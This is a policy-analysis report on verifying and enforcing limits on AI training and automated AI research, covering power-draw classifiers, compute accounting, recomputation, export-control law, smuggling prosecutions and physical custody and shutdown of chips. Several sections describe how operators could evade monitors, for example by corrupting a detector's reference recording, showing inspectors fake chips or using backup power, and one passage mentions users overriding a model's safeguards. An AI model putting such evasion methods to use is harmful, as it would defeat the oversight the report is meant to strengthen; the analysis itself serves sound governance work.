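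| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a site | A large training run from inference | At least 96% per five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected within a day |

How well a classifier works at a new site is less certain. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports how two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp performed on new recordings from the same type of chip. One caught all the training that ran alongside inference, but it also labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed the best-hidden run. A verifier would not have known in advance which result to expect.

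### Is the job above the limit?

Even if the verifier correctly identifies a training job, the job is still legal under most proposals if it is small enough. A few seconds of power readings can't show how long the job has been running or whether it continues work done elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for measuring a workload's size. Billing records give an upper bound on what a customer could have done, even if nobody knows what the job was. Readings of how busy the chips were can then lower that bound.

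A lower compute limit requires more accurate accounts of chip use. An H100 running at its rated speed would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours available each year. To rule out a single violation over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.03% of those hours. Under the limit of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, a violation would use almost a third of the site's annual capacity, so much less accurate accounts would be enough.

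A customer could also split a run among several cloud companies or accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of computing as well as the total, so that a company can notice a customer with enough chips for a large run before the total passes the limit. Tracking the rate is less useful against a state, which, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is in effect a single customer that can break a large job into many small, innocent-looking ones. The verifier then has to add up the unexplained computing at all sites.

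Making large training runs impractical may be easier than recognising them. According to Scher and colleagues, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the large updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need to guard the cables but would not have to see any code. The main risk is progress in training methods that need little communication, which would also make it easier to spread a run across several sites.

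### Is its purpose forbidden?

A ban on automated AI research is harder to monitor. A user who asks a model to find a bug in training code might be a student or might be building a prohibited successor model. The chips do the same kind of work in both cases, so a monitor can't distinguish them by measuring power use.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. Classifying chip activity could work for a ban on all new training, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to enforce this way, because the verifier would need to see what the job is about.

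Software could scan the content of inference, including users' prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools, and pass suspicious cases to a human. AI companies already scan their own services for prohibited uses. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to those uses, but hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything. Users or models might also disguise their requests. Unlike a power meter, the software would have access to private conversations, business plans and possibly military secrets.

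Reading content also has a coverage problem, because inference needs few chips and a research group could move its forbidden work to a small, unmonitored cluster. Scher therefore concludes that the method gives high confidence only if virtually all relevant clusters are monitored. Inspectors who read every conversation in the large data centres but miss many small clusters would learn little about a careful violator, despite learning a lot about ordinary users.

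Research experiments can be small too. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A secret group could therefore do a good deal of research within that limit, though it would need more chips to test whether its ideas worked for large models.

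A group that has developed a new method might want to use it on a large, monitored cluster, because most of the computing power is there. The verifier would then have another chance to detect it, because inspectors, or software acting for them, could review the code of every sizeable training run for unfamiliar methods. Scher regards this as especially valuable. Such reviews could keep the method off most of the world's chips, but they would not stop the research or the method's use in a large secret data centre.

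An authority could also let chips run only approved models. This would directly address the use of banned models, and would limit automated research if the approved models were not good enough at it. However, testers can't reliably show that a model lacks a particular ability, and methods for removing abilities are not very robust. Chips would also need a trustworthy way to prove which model they were running. Scher compares this to the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor track record.

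### Ten forbidden jobs among a million

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the data centres covered by an agreement run a million jobs a day, and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that detects 99% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones would raise about ten correct alarms and 10,000 false ones each day.

On an average day it would catch 9.9 of the ten forbidden jobs. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990 jobs, which is about 10,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. In general, if a share b of jobs is forbidden, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the chance that an alarm is real is

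db / (db + f(1 − b)).

If each alarm took an inspector one hour to resolve, the verifier would need about 1,250 people working eight-hour days. With the 3.1% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would need more than three times as many. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for there to be as many real alarms as false ones.

One way for the verifier to improve these odds is to ignore small jobs, as Heim and colleagues recommend for cloud companies. If only 1,000 of the million jobs were large enough to matter, and these included all ten forbidden ones, there would be about ten false alarms a day. But this works only for rules about large training runs. A banned model might need just a few chips, and a state can split its jobs into smaller ones.

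A second test could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a power sensor may mistake a service that reads long prompts for training every time, so repeating the test would not clear it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a permitted site would trigger about three alarms in the 288 five-minute windows of a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the whole day's readings into one test. They designed this test to give no more than one false alarm in 1,000 day-long runs.

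### Allowing only approved jobs

An agreement can make this easier by requiring the operator to declare each job in advance and get the authority's approval. Any other job breaks the rule, whether or not it is dangerous. The verifier then only has to check that the chips are doing what the operator declared, instead of looking for forbidden work among everything they might do. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that monitoring must be able to confirm that chips are running what was declared if an agreement permits some training runs, such as small ones or those for narrow, safe purposes.

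Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests whether a monitor can detect training from the current drawn by one H200. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) and built a detector from these recordings alone, without any examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in an inference service, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

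To evade this detector, an operator has to make the disguised work look like the particular job they declared. Making training look less like training isn't enough. This is an advantage over an ordinary classifier, which may fail on a disguise that its designers didn't think of.

The approach depends on good recordings of permitted work. If the verifier forgets to record a declared job, the detector raises an alarm nearly all the time, so someone will notice. It is worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording session, because the detector may then treat training as normal and stay silent. Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording and later test the detector with known training jobs. These jobs must closely resemble permitted work, because in one experiment a corrupted detector still recognised ordinary training but missed a well-hidden run. Conditions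 also change from day to day, and a detector using a reference recorded in about four minutes wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work, and innocent faults might also trigger it, as they can in checks that rely on recomputation. Each alarm would need an investigation, as anomalies do under nuclear safeguards.

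False alarms could still overwhelm the inspectors. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 raised false alarms at that rate, the site would produce about 270,000 a day. The verifier could probably dismiss most of them by checking whether many chips raise the alarm together, as they should during a large training run. Nobody has yet tested this on a cluster. The experiment used one small model, and a real operator might have hundreds of different jobs to declare.

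Approving jobs in advance therefore suits a data centre that serves a few fixed models all year, because it could obtain a standing approval for each. A general cloud company, whose customers start new programs every minute, would need an automatic approval system or would have to turn many customers away.

Someone also has to decide which declared jobs to approve. The network gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues, for example, would help show that traffic matches the declared work, but not whether that work is allowed. An operator could honestly declare an inference service and then let a customer use it for forbidden research.

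### Checking afterwards

A verifier that can't be sure what a chip is doing now may be able to find out later by recomputing a sample of the declared jobs on trusted computers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar method for customers who want to check an AI provider. It divides a training or inference job into blocks that the customer can check separately, which lets many computers share the work.

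Recomputation gives much stronger evidence than a power reading. A classifier can suggest that a power recording looks like inference, while a successful rerun shows that the declared program and data produce the recorded result. The verifier can also examine the code and, if the rules allow, the content.

However, recomputation checks only what the operator has declared, so it can't reveal an undeclared job directly. Scher and Thiergart would combine it with compute accounting, in which the verifier confirms the declared jobs and then calculates whether the chips had enough time left for a violation. The forbidden job may also have finished by the time these checks are done, which matters greatly for low training limits and model theft.

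Live monitoring and recomputation can support each other. The verifier could use live alarms to decide which records to recompute first, and add a random sample so that a dishonest operator who triggers no alarms doesn't escape attention. Recomputation could also resolve many false alarms without an inspector visiting the chips. A live monitor would still be necessary wherever an agreement relies on interrupting a violation before it is complete.

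### Chips in custody

If the custodian keeps the chips switched off, any computing is a violation, and the verifier only has to confirm that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement might need either a shutdown like this or continuous on-site monitoring until better tools are ready. *The Closing Window* treats switching the chips off as a last resort, since it would also end the economic benefits of inference.

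Custody helps less once the chips are in use again. Suppose a custodian runs a few approved models for the public and lets nobody else load software. The custodian then knows which model is running and that its weights don't change, without having to infer this from power use. But some users may still use the models for prohibited research. To prevent this, the custodian would have to read the content or offer only models that can't do such research, and would face the same difficulties as a monitor.

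If the former owners can submit their own programs, as owners of small clusters might under the MIRI draft, the custodian again can't be sure even whether a job is training or inference. Unlike a remote monitor, the custodian can refuse a program, inspect it before running it or cut the power, but it still has to recognise a forbidden job to use these powers well.

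## What can legal enforcement do while the operator still holds the machines?

A regulator who only monitors has to get the operator to stop a suspicious job. The law can impose duties that make violations easier to notice, let officials order an operator to stop, and punish refusal. American export control is the most developed working example, although it aims to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals rather than to limit what AI developers do.

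### Duties before anything goes wrong

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced the new remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round export rules by renting chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other listed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

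Suppliers must find out how the data centre's operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't say, the supplier is presumed to know about the forbidden use, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. The regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what happened inside the building.

The duties also continue after delivery. If a data centre starts serving listed companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a "transfer" that needs permission, even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator who had no part in importing the chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from that date to get a licence.

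The rule adds a reporting duty for chips going to five countries with a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These chips need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. If it is, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, destination, product and quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

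A ban on AI workloads could copy much of this. The law could require a licence for any training run above the limit and presume a violation if the operator couldn't account for what its chips had done. The regulator would then need less certainty about the workload than if it had to prove every forbidden run.

### Orders, seizures and forfeitures

Unlike a seizure, an order leaves the operator in possession of its machines, but it can still lead the operator to shut down a service. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a case from June 2026. After reports that users could override the safeguards on Anthropic's new model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18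 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began to restore the service.

The order worked, but Anthropic's own staff carried it out. The company still had the model and could switch it back on. Its American employees could presumably have kept using it internally, since the order applied to foreigners. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have prosecuted it, but stopping the service would have required someone else to take control of the machines or their power supply.

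Seizure gives the state possession of property, usually while a case is under way, and forfeiture makes the state the owner. The forfeited property is often money. In July 2025 the chip-design company Cadence agreed to $45 million in forfeitures for illegal exports to Chinese organisations that develop supercomputers. BIS imposed a further $95 million penalty for the exports, but neither payment could recover the technology.

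Officials may also prefer to leave machines running. In May 2026, BIS clarified which chip exports need a licence and let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

### What the rules cover in December 2026

The November rule depends mainly on who the customer is. What the chips compute matters only for an exemption covering systems that recommend products or content, and BIS would have to distinguish these systems from other AI work to enforce it. A foreign data centre can rent 750 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering the rule. At their rated speed, these chips would perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 16 days. An American company that trains a model for itself in Texas exports nothing, so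 the rule does not restrict its training.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. Cloud companies had operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could use this against BIS.

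The Chip Security Act moved closer to passing on 3 December, when the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The version a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some means of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The department could choose location checks, on-site audits or other methods, and chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

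Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits. If owners know when the auditors are coming, they can move evidence beforehand. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The requirement also covers only chips sent abroad, which is a larger gap for a ban on AI workloads.

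Malaysia is planning a simpler duty. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The government could then check whether a site's electricity use fits the number of chips it has declared. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the workload itself, because its extra duties depend on the computation used to train a model.

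### The White House accord

The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 does address what developers do at home. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The accord lists four measures for each company: internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. It sets no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

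A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States assessed the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four measures, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

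The accord could still be useful if Congress made it binding, which its text mentions as a possibility. Outside auditors with access to training runs would provide good evidence, but to enforce a ban they would have to report violations to a regulator who could order the company to stop.

### Two smuggling cases

Chip-smuggling prosecutions show how the law works against people who hide their actions. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company in California. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others used false paperwork to send servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 H100 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

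The reported charges don't give a total number of chips, but the order allows a rough estimate. If every server cost the same and held eight chips, a common design, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. One buyer with all of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. The arrest came at least 21 months after the shipments described in the charges, and the servers had already gone to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. An American court can imprison Lui if a jury convicts, but it can't send officers to China to collect the servers.

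In the second case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder, an employee and a contractor of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The three allegedly diverted servers worth more than $510 million through a company in Southeast Asia. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, they allegedly set out dummy servers in Supermicro boxes to fool inspectors after the real ones had left. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the employee is a fugitive.

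Prosecutors often investigate for months before bringing charges, so these delays don't show how long the authorities took to notice. Still, legislators evidently think detection is too slow. Two senators have proposed doubling the five-year time limit for export cases because smuggling often takes longer than that to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Another bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. Sixty days may be quick for a smuggling case, but a large data centre could finish a prohibited training run long before then.

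### When is the threat of punishment enough?

The law works best against companies that have a lot to lose. Anthropic obeyed the June order and negotiated instead of going to court. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid $252 million in February 2026 for illegal shipments to China in 2021 and 2022. It also agreed to audits and annual certifications, and BIS says the managers responsible no longer work there. Even a proposed law can change behaviour. Mint reported that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

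Large AI developers are similar to these companies. They have known offices, expensive data centres and employees who don't want to go to prison. If they are the only likely violators, a licence, good monitoring and a credible threat of prosecution might well be enough, and the chips could keep doing useful work.

Fines are a weaker threat when the prize is large. A company that cares only about money will obey if

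p × F > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and G is what the company expects to gain by cheating. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Suppose an AI law used the same formula for rented computing. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $840,000, so the maximum fine would be about $1.7 million. A developer who expected to earn $100 million from the model would pay it gladly, even if certain to be caught. Lawmakers could base the fine on the company's revenue instead, and prison adds a threat that money can't offset. But neither would deter someone who believed that the finished system would put them beyond the reach of the law.

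Violators abroad are harder to punish. American officials can threaten to withhold future chips from a foreign data centre, and the November rule also mentions import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats are weaker if the operator already has enough chips for the forbidden run or can buy them elsewhere. If the host state is responsible for the violation, its police and courts are unlikely to enforce the ban against it.

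### Custody needs legal authority too

To avoid these problems by taking the machines, a government needs a law that allows it to do so. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, because Congress had not given him any. The government had left the companies' managers running the mills in its name, so it did not have factual custody even during the takeover.

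Forfeiture laws apply to property linked to an offence, so they would not cover precautionary custody, which would take chips from owners who had done nothing wrong. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. At $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 100,000 new H100s would cost $3 billion, excluding the building and lost business. A rule that only restricts how owners use their chips is less likely to require compensation, which gives governments a financial reason to start with monitoring.

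Owners could also challenge the takeover in court, and customers might sue too. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government after the June order cut off its access to Anthropic's models, according to HSF Kramer. If a judge ordered the government to return the chips while a case was pending, the former operator could start a prohibited run before the final decision.

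Lawmakers could reduce this risk by authorising custody in advance for cases such as an operator refusing inspection or ignoring an order to stop. The law could let officials take over first and give the owner a prompt hearing afterwards, with compensation if the takeover was unjustified. Under an international agreement, the host state would need similar legislation before foreign inspectors could lawfully guard a privately owned data centre.

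## What does custody of chips and power consist of, and what does it guarantee?

Factual custody of AI chips means that the former operator can't use them unless the custodian acts. Establishing it takes several steps. Suppose the law lets officials take over a data centre with 10,000 AI chips after its owner refuses an inspection. They could change the locks in an afternoon, but they still wouldn't know whether all the chips were there, and the owner's engineers could keep running jobs remotely.

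Few of these steps need new technology. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously, though they expect gathering chips into declared sites would take considerable practical effort.

### From declaration to shutdown

| Step | What it proves | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the site and its chips | What the owner admits to having | Leave chips off the list |
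| Count the chips and record serial numbers | The declared chips are there on that day | Show fakes, or swap chips later |
| Move the chips or lock them in place | The chips are behind doors that the custodian controls | Log in from outside |
| Seal doors, racks and cable sockets | Nobody has opened them since the last check | Break a seal and accept discovery |
| Guard and film the site | Who and what went in or out | Bribe a guard or fake the video |
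| Disconnect the network and the power | Nobody can log in, and the chips have no electricity | Reconnect a cable or bring in a generator |
| Keep checking that nothing runs | The chips have done no work since the shutdown | Compute on chips elsewhere |

A chip count is easy to fake. Inspectors usually read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare them with the records. In the Supermicro smuggling case, the dummy servers allegedly carried serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAPS therefore recommends that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them round, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a message with its built-in key. This takes longer than reading a label, so an inspector might check serial numbers first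 and then confirm the result with signatures.

The custodian has to run the signature test before the shutdown, because fake chips look just like real ones when the power is off. Without the test, an owner could hand over fakes and keep using the real chips elsewhere. If 1% of the 10,000 chips were fake, a custodian who tested 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. To repeat the test later, the custodian would have to switch some chips back on, preferably in a separate room.

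It would also help to have a shared registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction, which Ansari likens to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. The registry could expose an owner who showed inspectors the same chips at two different sites. Inspectors also need to check the building, and Baker and colleagues suggest comparing data centres with their design documents, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to rule out hidden rooms with undeclared chips.

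Guards then have to make sure that nobody removes the chips. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles big enough to hold a missile. An H100 fits in a backpack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well. They would have more to check if the chips kept running, because some would fail and need replacing. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 would need about 45 replacements a year, and each would be a chance to smuggle out a working chip as a broken one.

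Seals and cameras reduce the number of guards needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. A seal shows that someone has been in, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Video has become less reliable because AI can now generate a convincing live picture of an undisturbed hall. IAPS suggests placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. A cheat would then have to fool several systems at once.

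### Consolidation in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would give each state 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days.

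Moving chips after that would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere. Under the draft, states should also keep sites accessible, for example within 12 hours of an international airport, and merge them further if there are too many to monitor.

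Whether chips have to move depends mainly on the size of the cluster. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place and in private hands if the owner could add the necessary security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities. The draft gives no general rule for sites in between, so the decision would presumably depend on how well inspectors could secure each one. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate.

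The 120-day deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but they concede that moving other chips could take longer if the declared sites had to expand first. They also describe a staged version covering sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would allow time to add inspectors, but it would also give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide their chips.

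Scher and colleagues think consolidation is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips, because current chips are not secure enough for remote supervision. Consolidation could be temporary, since they estimate that better security features would take another two to five years to develop. Adding these features to existing chips might take one or two years more, if the authorities already knew where the chips were.

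### Supervision and custody

Even after consolidation, the owner's staff would run the machines. Under the draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If either side refused, the run would be illegal, but an engineer could still start it. This is close supervision, similar to that at American nuclear power plants, where each plant has two resident government inspectors while the company's staff operate the reactor.

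The draft's shutdown rule also doesn't amount to custody. Inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that the chips stay off, but the rule doesn't specify who controls the power switch. If the owner's electricians turned the power back on, inspectors could report it but might not be able to stop it.

Four further steps would turn this supervision into factual custody:

- The custodian's own guards control the doors, and the owner's staff enter only with an escort.
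- The custodian controls the electricity supply, and the owner has no way to restore it.
- The custodian controls the network connections and the administrator accounts. Keys and model weights are harder to hold than chips, because people can copy them.
- The custodian's staff start every job. If the chips are off, nobody restarts them until an agreed procedure allows it.

The owner could keep legal title and even receive rent. Under an agreement between rivals, the custodian could be a joint team, with each side having its own lock on the doors and the main switch. The MIRI draft would already allow one element of such control, remote switches that let the agreement's governing council disable chips.

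### Cutting the power

Custody of the power supply lets the custodian shut off every chip in the building at once. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site with 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts. The custodian could cut this supply at several points.

The least disruptive method is to unplug individual servers, which leaves other computers in the building running. Cameras can show that the plugs stay out. The custodian could also take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, where anyone could see that they weren't running. Unplugging servers individually takes a lot of labour at a large site, and someone could plug them back in one at a time.

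Opening the switches at the substation is much quicker, but it also cuts off any non-AI computing in the same building. That could include important services, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips and other computing together. The MIRI draft also asks states to avoid mixed sites, but its reason is that they could make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. A substation switch is also easy to close again. For a longer shutdown, the custodian could remove transformers or the servers' power supply units and store them elsewhere. The owner would then need replacement parts as well as access to the site.

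Data centres also have backup power, usually batteries and diesel generators, and some generate all their own electricity. The shutdown that Scher and Thiergart describe therefore covers both the main and the backup supply. They would verify it by measuring the site's power draw, checking what generators it has and possibly using thermal imaging. The custodian should also remove any generator fuel and watch for deliveries. A determined state might still find another source, and Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But the chips would turn almost all that electricity into heat, which would be hard to hide from inspectors at the site.

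A dark hall is much easier to verify than a busy one. In a busy hall, the verifier has to account for all 13 megawatts, and 100 chips doing secret work would add only about 130 kilowatts, or 1%. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that. If the lights and cameras in a dark hall draw 20 kilowatts, the same 100 chips would raise the reading to 150 kilowatts. Even a single server with eight chips would raise the normal load by about half.

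Koopmanschap and Barten argue that complete shutdown remains reliable even if both monitoring and the normal power-off procedure leave doubts, because every chip sits in a controlled facility and the operator can cut all its power from a single point. Barnett and colleagues also consider it fairly simple to shut down a dangerous AI system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

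The claim is hard to dispute on its own terms, since a chip without electricity can't compute. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the authority has already found all the relevant chips. They consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and they don't assess legal obstacles or a state's objections to foreign control. There is a single cut-off point only if someone has dealt with the backup supply. In their account, the operator cuts the power. If the operator refuses, shutdown is reliable only if the custodian already controls the switch or can get to it.

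### Running, sealed or disabled

A custodian can keep chips running under its control, seal them without power, or disable them so that they wouldn't work even if someone restored the power. It can treat different halls differently, for example by keeping a chatbot service running in one building and sealing a former training cluster in another.

Chips left running keep most of their economic value, but they also remain available for prohibited work if the arrangement collapses. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. The LessWrong post *additional research for plan a* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares this hardware to "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect a large stock of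 chips to the paused work if the rules broke down. The post suggests a version of the plan that relies more on limiting the amount of computing power.

The danger increases if the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start, a rival six months behind the paused leader needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The scenario is illustrative, but it shows why a custodian should decide early whether to let new chips be added to the old ones. Sealing the existing chips would delay their misuse, but anyone who recaptured the site could eventually switch them back on.

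Disabling the chips protects against this too. A custodian could do it crudely today by removing parts that the servers need. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a more elegant method for future chips, with thousands of tiny locks built into each one. Each lock works in the same way:

1. When the chip powers on, the lock has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The lock generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority.
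3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence that works only for that number.
4. The lock checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation.
5. At zero, the lock blocks a small part of the chip that all computing depends on.

To disable a chip, the authority stops issuing licences for it, so there is no "off" signal for a thief to block. To use the chip without a licence, a thief would have to defeat most of its locks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. Cutting the power resets every allowance to zero, so someone who stole the chips and plugged them in elsewhere would still need new licences.

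Nobody can add these locks to existing chips, and new designs take years to reach the market and longer to replace older chips. Petrie designed them mainly to resist a well-funded private group and treats an attack by a state as the harder case. Licences enforced by a chip's built-in software could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years, but think such licences are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state unless cameras or other safeguards also protect the chips.

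The following table shows what each condition rules out, provided that the custodian keeps control and the locks work.

| Prohibited workload | Running under the custodian | Sealed and unpowered | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Ruled out if only the custodian can load software | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Further training of a model | Ruled out if only the custodian can load software | Ruled out | Ruled out |
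| Inference for automated AI research | Possible if users have access to a capable model | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Running a banned model | Ruled out if the custodian loads only approved models | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Work on undeclared chips | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if those chips have built-in locks |

Automated research is the main gap when chips are left running, while sealing chips mainly misses those that were never declared. Built-in locks could help with these, because even a chip in a secret data centre would stop working when its licence ran out. But the locks would do nothing about the millions of chips already in use.

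### What custody costs

Sealing chips means giving up all the permitted work they could do. At the assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, 10,000 H100s rented continuously would earn about $260 million a year. That is nearly as much as the chips cost new, at $30,000 each. AI chips are usually useful for only a few years, so the owner could not make up for a long shutdown later.

Scher and colleagues propose sealing only the chips that nobody can monitor well enough and letting the rest run. This is reasonable as long as the monitoring works. If it doesn't, more and more sites would have to shut down, and governments would come under pressure to accept weaker evidence to reopen them.

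Owners and governments also worry that foreign inspectors in a data centre might learn about trade secrets or military projects. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse to include military data centres at all. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might see this as unfair. It could also leave the weakest checks at the sites where a state would most like to hide a violation.

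Sealed chips are easier to inspect without exposing secrets than running ones. A guard who checks seals and power meters doesn't need to see any code, and the owner could remove sensitive data under supervision before the handover. But that data might include the model weights that the custodian is supposed to hold. A military could still object to having its chips switched off, even if nobody learned what it had used them for.

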